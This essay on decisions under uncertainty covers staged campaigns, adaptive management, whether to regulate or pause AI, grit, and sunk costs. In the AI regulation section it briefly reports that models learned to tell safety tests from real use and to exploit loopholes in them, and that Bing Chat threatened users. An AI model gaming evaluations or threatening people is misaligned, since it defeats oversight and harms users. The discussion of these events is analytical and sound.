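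The first condition is nearly always met, because people know so little about most ecosystems. The other two are harder to meet. A forest may take decades to respond to a new policy, and a permit to fill in a wetland can't be undone. But an agency that will decide on many similar permits can still learn from the effects of the first and use them to decide on the rest.

Doremus also warns that a promise to adapt later can be an excuse for delay. An agency can put off an unpopular limit on fishing or water use by saying it will act if monitoring reveals a problem. This is almost the reverse of act-then-learn, because the agency is waiting while it claims to be learning.

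Most agencies that practise adaptive management use the passive form. That can be sensible, because an active experiment often means choosing a policy that managers think is worse, and the experiment may add little to what they would learn anyway. If the number of ducks that hunters kill already varies a lot from year to year, biologists can learn from those differences without changing the rules. Experiments are more useful when a policy never changes, since managers can then learn from monitoring only how nature responds to that one policy.

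Experiments can also endanger what managers are supposed to protect. Doremus writes that the US Fish and Wildlife Service was reluctant to allow experimental floods on the Colorado River because they might harm the Kanab ambersnail, a rare species. Doremus treats this as excessive caution that may have hindered learning. But the agency's job was to protect the snail, and a failed experiment might have done permanent harm.

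### Reasons to avoid learning

Gregory writes in *Learning and Adaptive Management* that adaptive management "rarely" succeeds in practice, partly because institutions respond inflexibly to what they learn. Johnson and Pine argue that officials often have good reasons of their own to avoid learning. A written prediction makes it easy for critics to show that an official was wrong. Changing a policy can look like admitting a mistake, and agencies tend to promote people who follow procedures and avoid conflict. Many programmes therefore have "data but no learning", in Johnson and Pine's words, because they collect information for years without anyone stating what result would change the policy.

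The foundation's director would face a similar temptation. Under the staged plan, the foundation has a 58% chance of stopping and having to tell its board that it wasted $0.5 million. A director who is afraid of blame may prefer to commit the whole $2 million at once, even though that plan is worth less, because no one could tell from the vote that the campaign made no difference.

Johnson and Pine base their argument on case studies and their own experience, not on a count of how often officials avoid evidence. Governments may also fail to learn for simpler reasons. Wang and Yang summarise several studies in which policymakers misread evidence, for example by paying too little attention to where a study took place or how uncertain its results were. One study they cite found that training policymakers to judge cause and effect made them ask for better evidence and respond to it more.

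Training should help a great deal if officials mainly lack skill, but if they mainly fear blame, it will help only if their employers also stop punishing them for changing their minds. Johnson and Pine recommend both, and they also want agencies to keep a written record of each decision, the reasons for it and what happened next. Such a record would be useful in China, where Wang and Yang found that the government rarely cancels a failed experiment openly. It usually just stops expanding it, which makes it harder for others to learn from the failure.

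### What a first step needs

To learn from its opening phase, the foundation needs a comparison. Suppose 40 members of the legislature are undecided. The foundation could pick 20 at random and lobby only those 20 for two months. If it lobbied all 40 and many came out in favour of the law, it couldn't tell whether they were responding to the campaign or to something in the news.

It also needs a signal that it can measure well before the vote, such as how many members publicly support the law. Suppose that 10% of undecided members would do so within two months anyway, and that a campaign that works raises this to 30% among those it lobbies. The foundation decides to continue only if the lobbied group produces at least two more supporters than the other group. It will then continue in 85% of the cases in which the campaign works and in 21% of those in which it doesn't. The plan's expected value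 is:

(0.34 × 10) + (0.54 × 1.5) = $4.2 million

That is $2.2 million more than the sure option. It is less than the $2.47 million that a 90% accurate signal would give, but still better than committing everything at once. The figure is probably a little too high. Members talk to one another, so lobbying one may also influence another in the comparison group. Some early supporters would have voted for the law anyway, so the campaign changed only when they announced their support.

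The foundation should set the date of its review and the two-supporter rule before it starts. Otherwise, people who have already put months into the campaign will find it easy to explain away a disappointing result. The foundation must also be free to act on the result. If it has already promised the full $2 million to its partners, it can't save any money by stopping after a bad result, so the opening phase no longer serves as a test of whether to continue.

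## Should governments regulate AI before the evidence is settled?

The foundation can stop its staged campaign after a bad signal and lose only $0.5 million. Governments deciding whether to regulate AI would also like to start with a step they can reverse, but experts disagree about which steps those are.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, say that governments face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

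Waiting may not produce better evidence. The February 2026 International AI Safety Report found that safety testing before release had become less reliable since the first edition in January 2025, because more models could tell tests from real use or exploit loopholes in the tests. Evidence also goes out of date. The report said that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and newer systems have already exceeded that.

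### The precedents of tobacco and fossil fuels

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments with too high a standard of evidence will neglect some risks altogether. Some harms are hard to measure, and companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A good record can also create false confidence. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew safely nine times before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

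Industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer wrote that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Casper and colleagues print these statements beside one from a 2024 letter against SB 1047, with the topics blanked out, and invite readers to guess which is about AI. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret the industry's campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

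Tobacco and climate change support different conclusions about regulating AI early. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing strong evidence. The tobacco precedent therefore doesn't show that governments should act on weak evidence. Climate change is a closer match for AI, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone could detect it. But Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the warnings proved right. To judge how much weight an early warning deserves, a government would need to know how often such warnings prove right, which the paper doesn't report.

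The precedents better support the narrower claim that companies may know things the public doesn't. Fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change while predicting severe harm in internal reports. When companies may have such information, governments need a way to see it.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but not process rules, because process rules help produce the missing evidence.

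The paper lists 15 goals of this kind. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems with the government, even systems they never release. They would assess each system's risks, have an independent organisation do the same, and report serious incidents. They would also document how much computing power they use and whether they have a procedure for shutting a system down. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and protect employees who report violations. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which would put pressure on any company that did less. By the paper's count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the goals, and Britain and the United States met one each.

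Companies have a reason not to keep such records voluntarily, since an engineer's written warning can help the other side win a lawsuit. But *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has voluntarily published a measure of how its base models have improved over time and agreed to admit some outside evaluators. A company that discloses voluntarily can still decide what to leave out.

One objection to the 15 goals is that they would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts, though this doesn't help a smaller company that hasn't. Another objection is that reporting rules lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information. That is a fair reply if somebody can interpret the reports. An agency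 without enough skilled staff could end up with the "data but no learning" that Johnson and Pine found in environmental programmes.

### What early rules can lock in

Many people who ask for more evidence have serious reasons. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that "highly committal" AI policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't show that it's wrong.

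Bommasani and colleagues set out their position in 2025, listing company ties and citing tobacco and fossil fuels as cases where the appeal to evidence was abused. They said governments shouldn't remain idle and should encourage testing before release, require major companies to disclose their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Much of this matches the 15 goals, so the two groups disagree mainly about substantive rules.

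Bommasani and colleagues want AI rules to depend on marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. This can change which rule looks best. For example, if the fear is that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, it may be more effective to regulate the companies that sell the necessary materials, which would also stop attackers who don't use AI.

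A law has to define what it covers, and an early definition can be wrong. Many proposals apply to any system trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. A ban based on training alone could therefore miss dangerous systems and stop harmless ones. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power can be a poor guide to risk, but they think it is good enough for a registration rule, because a mistake would only mean some paperwork for a company.

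Legislatures may also be slow to repeal a bad law, and just as slow to pass a good one later if they wait. In the Washington lobbying study, policy on most issues hadn't changed after four years. This slowness is therefore a problem both for regulating early and for waiting.

A law that is easy to repeal needs less evidence behind it. Suppose the foundation's law is equally likely to be worth $300 million or to cost the public $100 million, which keeps its average value at $100 million. In a year everyone will know which is true, whether or not the law has passed. If the legislature waits, a good law will be worth only $240 million and it can reject a bad one, so waiting is worth $120 million on average. That is better than passing a permanent law now. Suppose instead that the legislature passes the law now and can repeal it after a year, by which time a bad law will have cost $20 million.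 The law is then worth:

(0.5 × 300) − (0.5 × 20) = $140 million

A clause that ends the law after a year unless the legislature renews it would make acting early better than waiting. The foundation's campaign, which adds 4 percentage points to the law's chance of passing, would then be worth $5.6 million instead of $4 million. This assumes that legislators would let a bad law expire even if some companies benefited from it.

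### If-then commitments

People who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. An if-then commitment specifies in advance how to respond to a particular finding. For example, a company might promise not to release a model without certain safeguards if tests show the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Skeptics give up little by agreeing, since they don't expect this to happen, and people who expect it soon get a planned response without first having to convince the skeptics. Governments already use rules like this in budgeting and disaster planning.

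In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage risks as their models improved. Most such measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law.

The wording of the condition can determine whether a company has to act. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If the companies had promised to act only on proof of danger, the same test results would not have obliged them to add safeguards.

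An if-then commitment also depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that a test detects the ability 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 2%. If models learn to recognise the test, and the test then detects the ability only half the time, that chance is 11%. A company could then keep its promise and still release a dangerous model.

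### The 2026 dispute over a pause

A halt to the development of more capable AI would be a much bigger commitment than any reporting rule. The idea became much more prominent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies, including his own, to slow down (EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*). The campaign group Fight for the Future replied in its *Statement* (2026) that nobody should trust the industry to regulate itself, but that people should take its warnings seriously and demand strict regulation. Amodei has since published a second essay setting out five things AI legislation should include.

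Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wants a pause now. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. This is a rough estimate, reflecting several basic disputes that Irving expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course.

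Reed's summary of an interview with Irving gives one reason for that expectation. AI companies have plausible plans for keeping their systems under control, but all the evidence for those plans comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways. The plans might fail with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, but accepts that it might take 10 to 20.

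Irving's case for acting now doesn't depend on the exact figure of 50%, which critics can fairly question. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, say that estimates of this kind aren't meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them. Whatever the figure, if the important evidence can't arrive in time, waiting for it has no value, and a government has to compare the harms of the two possible mistakes.

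Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little. Grace thinks badly designed rules would mostly slow AI down by accident, which is the less harmful mistake. Grace compares refusing to stop AI for fear of never restarting it to being on fire and refusing to be put out in case you can never get warm again. Grace sees little risk of an extremely long halt, because people wouldn't forget about something so valuable.

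On the online forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, arguing that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's survival. In this account, AI progress depends on long-term improvements in computer chips and on rapidly growing investment. Investment relies on momentum and investors scare easily, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little research funding, and progress would be hard to restart.

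Grace and wolajacy both want to avoid an irreversible mistake, but they disagree about which mistake that is. A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Score extinction as 0, a future with safe superintelligence as 1, and a future that never builds superintelligence as s, somewhere in between. Let r be the chance of extinction without a pause, r′ the chance if development resumes after a pause, and q the chance that a pause never ends. Going ahead scores 1 − r on average, while pausing scores qs + (1 − q)(1 − r′). If s is less than 1 − r′, pausing is better when:

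q < (r − r′) ÷ (1 − r′ − s)

The table uses Irving's 50% and a more optimistic 10%, and assumes that the time gained by pausing would reduce either risk by a fifth.

| Risk without a pause | Risk after a pause | Score if nobody ever builds superintelligence | A pause is better if its chance of being permanent is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.5 | 100% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.1 | 20% |
| 10% | 8% | 0.5 | 4.8% |
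| 10% | 8% | 0.1 | 2.4% |

Someone who accepts Irving's 50% risk estimate and thinks life without superintelligence could still be fairly good should support a pause unless it is certain to be permanent. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and sees a future without superintelligence as little better than extinction should oppose a pause with even a 3% chance of being permanent. If a pause wouldn't make AI any safer, it isn't worth any risk of permanence.

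### Would a pause end?

Opponents of a pause can point to the lasting bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit, which countries may never lift. But few investors or governments are waiting to spend huge sums on human cloning, whereas many would want to restart AI. The argument about investment also supports a long delay better than a permanent one. If chips keep improving, as wolajacy expects, restarting will get cheaper every year. Funding also returned after the AI winters of the 1970s and 1980s.

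There was a small test of reversibility in 2026. Commenters on a mid-year post, *AI pause the case for ASAP*, mention that the US government had asked OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 model. By December, OpenAI had released the more advanced GPT-6.2 Astra. This is weak evidence about a real pause because the request applied to a release, and research could continue in the meantime.

The post also argues that pausing once would make it easier to pause again, since governments would have built the institutions needed and the public would have seen it was possible. A commenter replies that lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic created organised opposition to such measures. Another thinks an early pause is about equally likely to help or hurt the chances of a later one. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) headlines a debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo with a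 related worry, that the public still wouldn't grasp the stakes if a pause came now. Nobody has measured any of these effects.

A pause is less likely to become permanent if its supporters say in advance what would end it. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, proposes one such condition in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Speaking in a private capacity, he says that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal the technology, and competition would then keep the companies from slowing down, however badly their models were behaving. A pause of this kind would preserve the option to slow down later.

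Supporters of a global pause also disagree about whether one company should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a campaign focused on getting companies to stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, warns that if the leading companies paused, their rivals would catch up and the companies would take more risks. In the calculation, a pause by one company could make r′ higher than r.

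In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests a version that avoids some of this danger. One company would stop trying to make its models more capable and move its researchers to safety and product work. If other companies didn't follow, it would start training again. This is an if-then commitment, but the company would have to judge whether its rivals were really following, and might lose part of its lead while finding out.

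Evidence can't settle the whole dispute, because s is partly a value judgement. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, the technology newsletter Stratechery says the idea of a regulatory regime for intelligence is so unpleasant that it would be better to take the gamble: "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." Other opponents fear that the powers needed to enforce a global pause could lead to permanent tyranny, so they would give a future with a permanent pause a very low score even if AI never harmed anyone.

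### Protests for a pause

Campaigners have mostly asked companies for conditional promises. One organiser, commenting on *AI pause the case for ASAP*, expected more than 110 people to march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 11 July 2026. The marchers planned to ask the companies' leaders to commit publicly to pausing if others did too. Campaigners followed this with the Freeze AI walkout in October and a hunger strike in November.

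The same organiser claims earlier protests worked. After one protest, Anthropic wrote that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and OpenAI wrote that it expected coordination to become more important, including on slowing development. The organiser believes the protest was instrumental in these statements, particularly OpenAI's, but says the reasons have to stay private for now. The statements also dealt with AI systems that do AI research, a subject the companies had their own reasons to raise, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the protest prompted them.

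The organiser's account of an earlier hunger strike aimed at Google DeepMind is more specific. The strikers wanted Demis Hassabis, the company's head, to say whether it would pause if everyone else did. Months later a journalist asked him this, and he answered. The protest may well have led people to ask the question, but an answer in an interview doesn't bind the company. The autumn protests also can't explain Amodei's call for a slowdown, because he made it in September, before the walkout and the November hunger strike began.

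## When should a campaigner persist and when stop?

The foundation's staff know their campaign will almost certainly not determine whether the law passes. They still have to work on it for months, ask other people to join, and choose what to do when it goes badly. Knowing the odds accurately helps them decide whether to start, but may make it harder to keep going.

### Can belief create success?

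The mathematician W. K. Clifford thought it was wrong to believe anything without enough evidence. His example, as God and the Good Life's *Take a Leap of Faith* explains, was a shipowner who trusts a ship without good evidence that it is seaworthy, and who is responsible for the deaths when it sinks. The philosopher William James replied in an 1896 lecture, "The Will to Believe", that believing something can sometimes help make it true. In a passage that The Daily Omnivore's *The Will to Believe* (2013) quotes, James observes that people often come to like someone who already trusts that they will. Someone who waits for proof of being liked usually doesn't get it.

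James had earlier written about a climber who can escape a mountain only by a dangerous leap. Confidence steadies the climber, who may die by doubting: "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself" (*Self-Verifying Beliefs (James)*).

Confidence can improve the odds without making success certain. Suppose the climber's chance of landing safely is 40%, plus 0.3 percentage points for each percentage point of confidence. A climber who feels certain of success then has only a 70% chance. Confidence matches the actual chance only at about 57%, because 40 + (0.3 × 57) is about 57.

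The climber also doesn't need to believe in success to have a reason to jump. If staying on the ledge means death, a 10% chance is worth taking. Likewise, the foundation can pay for a campaign it thinks has a 4% chance of being decisive. James's argument matters most when the result depends on how the believer performs. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, accept that confidence is most of what a public speaker needs, but warn that overconfident people may underestimate the work a goal requires. James's argument matters less for a vote in a legislature, which depends mainly on what other people do, or for Clifford's shipowner, who could not keep a ship afloat by trusting it.

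### Resolving to do something difficult

The philosopher Berislav Marušić thinks people who decide to quit smoking should believe they will succeed, even though they know many others have failed. In his view, if an action is up to them, they should settle whether they will do it by asking whether it is worth doing, instead of predicting their behaviour from other people's failures. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, describe the problem as how to consider evidence without turning a decision into an estimate of what one will do. A high failure rate can still be a reason not to make the resolution, or to prepare better.

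A stricter rule would allow people to promise only what the evidence suggests they will do. Brinkerhoff's *The Promising Puzzle* (2021) points out that this rule seems to forbid some of the most important promises, such as a promise to stay faithful.

Marušić counts an action as up to someone if they will not fail as long as they keep trying. A difficult action can still be up to someone, he says in 3:16 AM's *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, because people who give in to temptation do so by their own choice. But most political goals are not up to the campaigner in this sense. A volunteer can resolve to phone 20 legislators a week until the vote, and can believe they will do it even if most volunteers drop out. They can't decide whether the law passes, because they could make every call and still lose.

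Morton and Paul think that even someone starting a doctorate usually doesn't know whether continued effort will be enough, so it is reasonable for them to watch for evidence that it won't be.

### How much bad news should it take?

Morton and Paul also see a danger in reacting too quickly. Hard projects usually go through periods when they seem to be failing, so people who quit whenever another option looks more promising will need a lot of luck to finish one. They think grit is partly a way of responding to evidence. Each person habitually requires evidence of a certain strength before changing their mind, which Morton and Paul call an evidential threshold. Evidence about a distant goal often supports a range of reasonable conclusions, and within that range a person can use a higher threshold after committing to the goal.

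For example, a student who is still choosing a subject might rule out English after one disastrous grade. Once she has committed to physics, a single bad exam shouldn't be enough to make her quit, even if it would convince an uninvolved observer that she is likely to fail. She should still remember the result and use it to change how she studies. If bad results keep coming, she should eventually lower her estimate of her chances sharply.

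Commitment doesn't change the meaning of evidence a person already had. If an adult has often tried and failed to run a mile in under ten minutes, resolving to become a world-class runner doesn't make it reasonable to expect that they will.

Suppose the foundation starts with a 40% chance that its campaign works and will stop if the chance falls below 20%. Three legislators it hoped to persuade then refuse, one after another. If a refusal is twice as likely when the campaign doesn't work as when it does, the chance falls to 25%, then 14%, then 8%, and the foundation should stop after the second refusal. If a refusal is only 1.25 times as likely, the chance is still 25% after all three. When past campaigns don't show which ratio is right, a committed director might reasonably use the lower one, which allows the campaign to continue through more refusals. But the director has to choose the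 ratio before the refusals arrive, and has to use the higher one if good data support it.

*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that Morton and Paul can't explain how a person's reasoning before a commitment fits with their reasoning afterwards. The physics student seems to judge the same kind of exam result by two standards. Morton and Paul answer on practical grounds that only someone who has to keep going needs protection from despairing too early.

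They also think this protection can be too risky for people who would be badly hurt by failing. A low-income student who stays in a difficult course and fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college. A campaign group with six months of money left is in a similar position, and should respond to bad news sooner than a rich foundation would.

### Hope and room to act

Many activists would say they hope to win, not that they expect to. On the standard philosophical account, to hope for something is to want it and to think it possible but not certain. A campaigner who thinks victory has a 4% chance can therefore hope for it without self-deception. The account seems incomplete, because two people can want a law equally and agree that it has a 4% chance, yet one is hopeful and the other despairs. Some philosophers add that hopeful people focus on how success might come about.

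Morton and Paul doubt that hope can justify persisting when someone has other good options. They think the best cases for hope involve people with no real alternative, such as those facing a serious illness or an unjust prison sentence. A writer who spends years on a novel they expect to fail gives up other things they could have done with the time. Similarly, hope may help the foundation's staff keep working, but it can't show that the campaign is better than the sure option.

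The writer Rebecca Solnit argues in *Hope in the Dark* that uncertainty gives people room to act. In her view, optimists and pessimists both think they know what will happen, which excuses both from doing anything. Her argument is a good answer to someone who insists that failure is inevitable, particularly where people may be hiding their discontent, as in Eastern Europe before 1989. But some outcomes, such as the result of a coin toss, are uncertain and still beyond a person's influence.

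### Do people join because they expect to win?

Leaders often want to sound more confident than they are because they assume people will join only if they expect to win. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested a related assumption, that people are more likely to protest if they expect others to. A week before Hong Kong's annual democracy march on 1 July 2016, the researchers asked 1,234 university students whether they planned to go and how many of the others they thought were planning to. In fact, 17% planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to about two-thirds of the students, chosen at random. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone.

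The published percentages imply these numbers of marchers:

| Student's earlier guess | Marched without hearing the true figure | Marched after hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students who learned that more people planned to march than they had thought were 2.1 percentage points less likely to go, while those who learned that fewer did were 6.4 points more likely to go. These results depend on only 37 marchers, and the 2.1-point fall could easily be due to chance, though the evidence for the 6.4-point rise is stronger. Students reported their own attendance, but a separate test suggested that they answered most sensitive political questions honestly.

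The students thought a bigger protest was more likely to succeed, so the prospect of success evidently wasn't enough to get them to join. They also thought a bigger protest was more likely to provoke a crackdown. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may also have stayed away because they felt that they weren't needed at a big march, or that going would do less to show their friends how committed they were. The evidence for each explanation is only suggestive.

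Rioters in Granovetter's model join only when enough others have, which is the opposite of what happened in Hong Kong. Cantoni and colleagues think Granovetter's pattern may be more common in a single protest that will either bring down a dictator or end in defeat. They expect results like Hong Kong's in long-running movements under partly democratic governments.

People may also keep protesting for reasons other than their views about the cause. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that used indirect incentives to get some Hong Kong students to attend one protest. Those students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed.

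A leader who exaggerates the odds may therefore keep some supporters at home. Exaggeration also makes ordinary setbacks look like incompetence. Suppose each of a movement's campaigns has a 10% chance of winning, but its leader says 60%. Three campaigns in a row would all fail 73% of the time at the true odds, but only 6% of the time at the claimed odds, so supporters who believed the leader will think something has gone badly wrong. The leader could truthfully say that the result is uncertain and that more help would improve the odds. The Hong Kong experiment didn't test that message, but its results give no reason to think the message would recruit fewer people than a promise of victory.

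### Scoring progress in log odds

In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to stay motivated when success looks almost impossible. He thought that humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI, and that people would find it hard to care about moving its chances "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that they score their work by how much it raised the log odds of survival, and called the score "dignity". If p is the chance of success:

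log odds = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

Each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit.

| Change in the chance of success | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.015 |
| From 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.058 |
| From 30% to 34% | 4 | 0.265 |

Raising a law's chance of passing from 1% to 2% is about 18 times as large a change in log-odds as raising it from 50% to 51%. But both add the same expected value, which is $1 million if the law is worth $100 million.

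One argument for measuring progress in log odds is that it gives fairer credit when a long shot needs many improvements. Starting from a 1% chance of success, seven doublings of the odds raise the chance to 56%. The first doubling adds one percentage point and the last adds 17, but the last adds that much only because the others came before it. In log odds, each doubling counts equally, as one bit. People who disagree about the starting chance can also agree on a score, because a project that doubles the odds is worth one bit whether the chance was 1% or 20%.

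Logarithms are also convenient when chances multiply. Howes (2021), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, describes a model that splits the chance of extinction into the chance that a disaster begins, the chance that it then grows, and so on. *What is the theoretical basis for maximizing E[log(value)]?* notes that the chance of surviving several independent dangers is the product of the chances of surviving each, and that taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.

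But for a single goal with a known starting point, the plan that adds the most bits also adds the most percentage points, so the new score can't improve the choice. When the choice is between goals, the score can lead to a worse decision. Suppose the foundation could instead raise the chance of another $100 million law from 1% to 2%. Measured in log odds, that gain is almost four times as large as the gain from its own campaign, but it adds only $1 million in expected value, compared with the campaign's $4 million.

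The score can also mislead someone who doesn't know how bad the situation is. Suppose a campaigner thinks a cause is equally likely to have a 1% or a 50% chance of success. One project would help only in the bad case, raising 1% to 2%, and another would help only in the good case, raising 50% to 60%. The first project gains more bits on average (0.51 compared with 0.29), but it raises the overall chance of success by only half a percentage point, while the second raises it by five. The campaigner can avoid this mistake by averaging the chances before converting them to log odds.

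The motivational argument depends on the person. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the goal of raising the log odds but finds talk of dying depressing. He reports that Yudkowsky's pessimism had also hurt a leading researcher's motivation. Ladish prefers the card-game phrase "play to your outs", which means that a losing player works out which cards could still win the game and plans for those, without pretending they are likely to come.

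Commenters replied that people facing a real problem, unlike card players, don't know what their outs are. Someone who wrongly thinks they have found the only way to win may take reckless risks for it. Ladish agrees that nobody should assume a convenient but unlikely plan will work. Each additional assumption makes success less likely, and a plan that needs three independent pieces of luck, each with a 20% chance, works less than 1% of the time.

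### Deciding when to stop

Money that a campaigner has already spent is not a reason to continue, because stopping won't bring it back. Suppose the foundation has spent its $2 million when the legislature postpones the vote, and continuing would cost another $1 million. If the extra money has a 15% chance of making the campaign work, it is worth $1.5 million and the foundation should spend it, even though $3 million would have been too much to pay at the start. If the chance is 8%, the extra money is worth only $0.8 million and the foundation should stop. The staged campaign was worth finishing once most of the money had gone for the same reason: only the remaining cost matters.

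People often fail to reason this way. In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported that people who had paid full price for theatre season tickets went to more plays in the first half of the season than people who had been given a discount at random. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students divided a company's research money between its divisions. When the chosen division did badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited the choice. Researchers call this escalation of commitment. This tendency is a reason to have someone other than a campaign's founder decide whether the campaign should continue.

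A campaigner can also decide in advance when to review the campaign and what will count as failure, as the foundation did with its two-supporter rule. The staff then don't have to reconsider the campaign after every setback, which gives them much of the protection that Morton and Paul want from grit. They should still stop early if something decisive happens, such as the bill's sponsor withdrawing it.

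Campaigners can stop a campaign without abandoning its purpose. Quartz's *Knowing when to quit is as important as having grit* recommends leaving an unattainable goal and taking up another. An organisation can also keep its goal and change its method. MIRI (2024) said it was now prioritising policy and communications over technical AI safety research, and aimed to persuade governments to shut down development of the most advanced systems.

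The hardest problem in deciding when to stop is that many successful movements would have failed an early review. The British House of Commons rejected William Wilberforce's bill to abolish the slave trade in 1791, and Parliament didn't abolish the trade until 1807. In the Washington lobbying study, 68 issues had seen no change after two years. Ten of these had changed after four years and 58 had not, assuming none of the early changes on other issues was reversed.

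Suppose that 5% of campaigns eventually succeed, and that 80% of the successes and 98% of the failures have won nothing after two years. A campaign that has won nothing by then still has a 4% chance of success, so its organisers have learned little from the lack of wins. They need a sign that successful campaigns seldom show. If 30% of eventual successes and 80% of failures gain no new allies in two years, a campaign without new allies has only a 2% chance. Nobody has measured such rates across many movements, and histories of famous victories leave out the failures.

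## Is it reasonable to prefer a smaller, surer good?

If the foundation took the sure $2 million instead, it would never have to decide when to stop its campaign. Someone could accept all the foundation's numbers and still prefer the sure option, because they care about the chance of a bad result as well as the average.

### Giving bad results more weight

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility makes this preference precise. It starts from an option's worst result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. For an option with two possible results:

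value = worse result + r(p) × (better result − worse result)

Here p is the chance of the better result, and r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², so that an even chance of doing better counts as a quarter. This is the same as imagining two independent runs of the gamble and counting only the worse result, which is good only if both runs go well, with probability p × p. The theory drops the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, that a part shared by two gambles can't affect which one a person prefers.

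The foundation can apply these weights either to how the world will turn out, counting the law's benefits whoever causes them, or to the difference its own money will make. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| What the foundation measures | Campaign | Sure option |
|---|---|---|
| How the world turns out, by expected value | 34 | 32 |
| The difference it makes, by expected value | 4 | 2 |
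| How the world turns out, with p² weights | 0.34² × 100 = 11.56 | 2 + (0.30² × 100) = 11 |
| The difference it makes, with p² weights | 0.04² × 100 = 0.16 | 2 |

The campaign's expected value is $2 million higher on either measure. With the cautious weights, the campaign is still better if the foundation considers how the world turns out, but much worse if it considers its own contribution. The law may pass or fail whatever the foundation does, and under the sure option it has a 70% chance of failing. The campaign seems reckless only to someone who ignores that risk and worries about having wasted $2 million.

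Caution about the world doesn't always favour the campaign. With these weights, raising the law's chance of passing by 4 percentage points beats the sure option only if that chance is already above 23%. But if the foundation also counts other uncertain events that affect the public and are unrelated to the law, such as wars and recessions, those mostly determine which possible futures are worse, and the campaign is worth close to its full $4 million.

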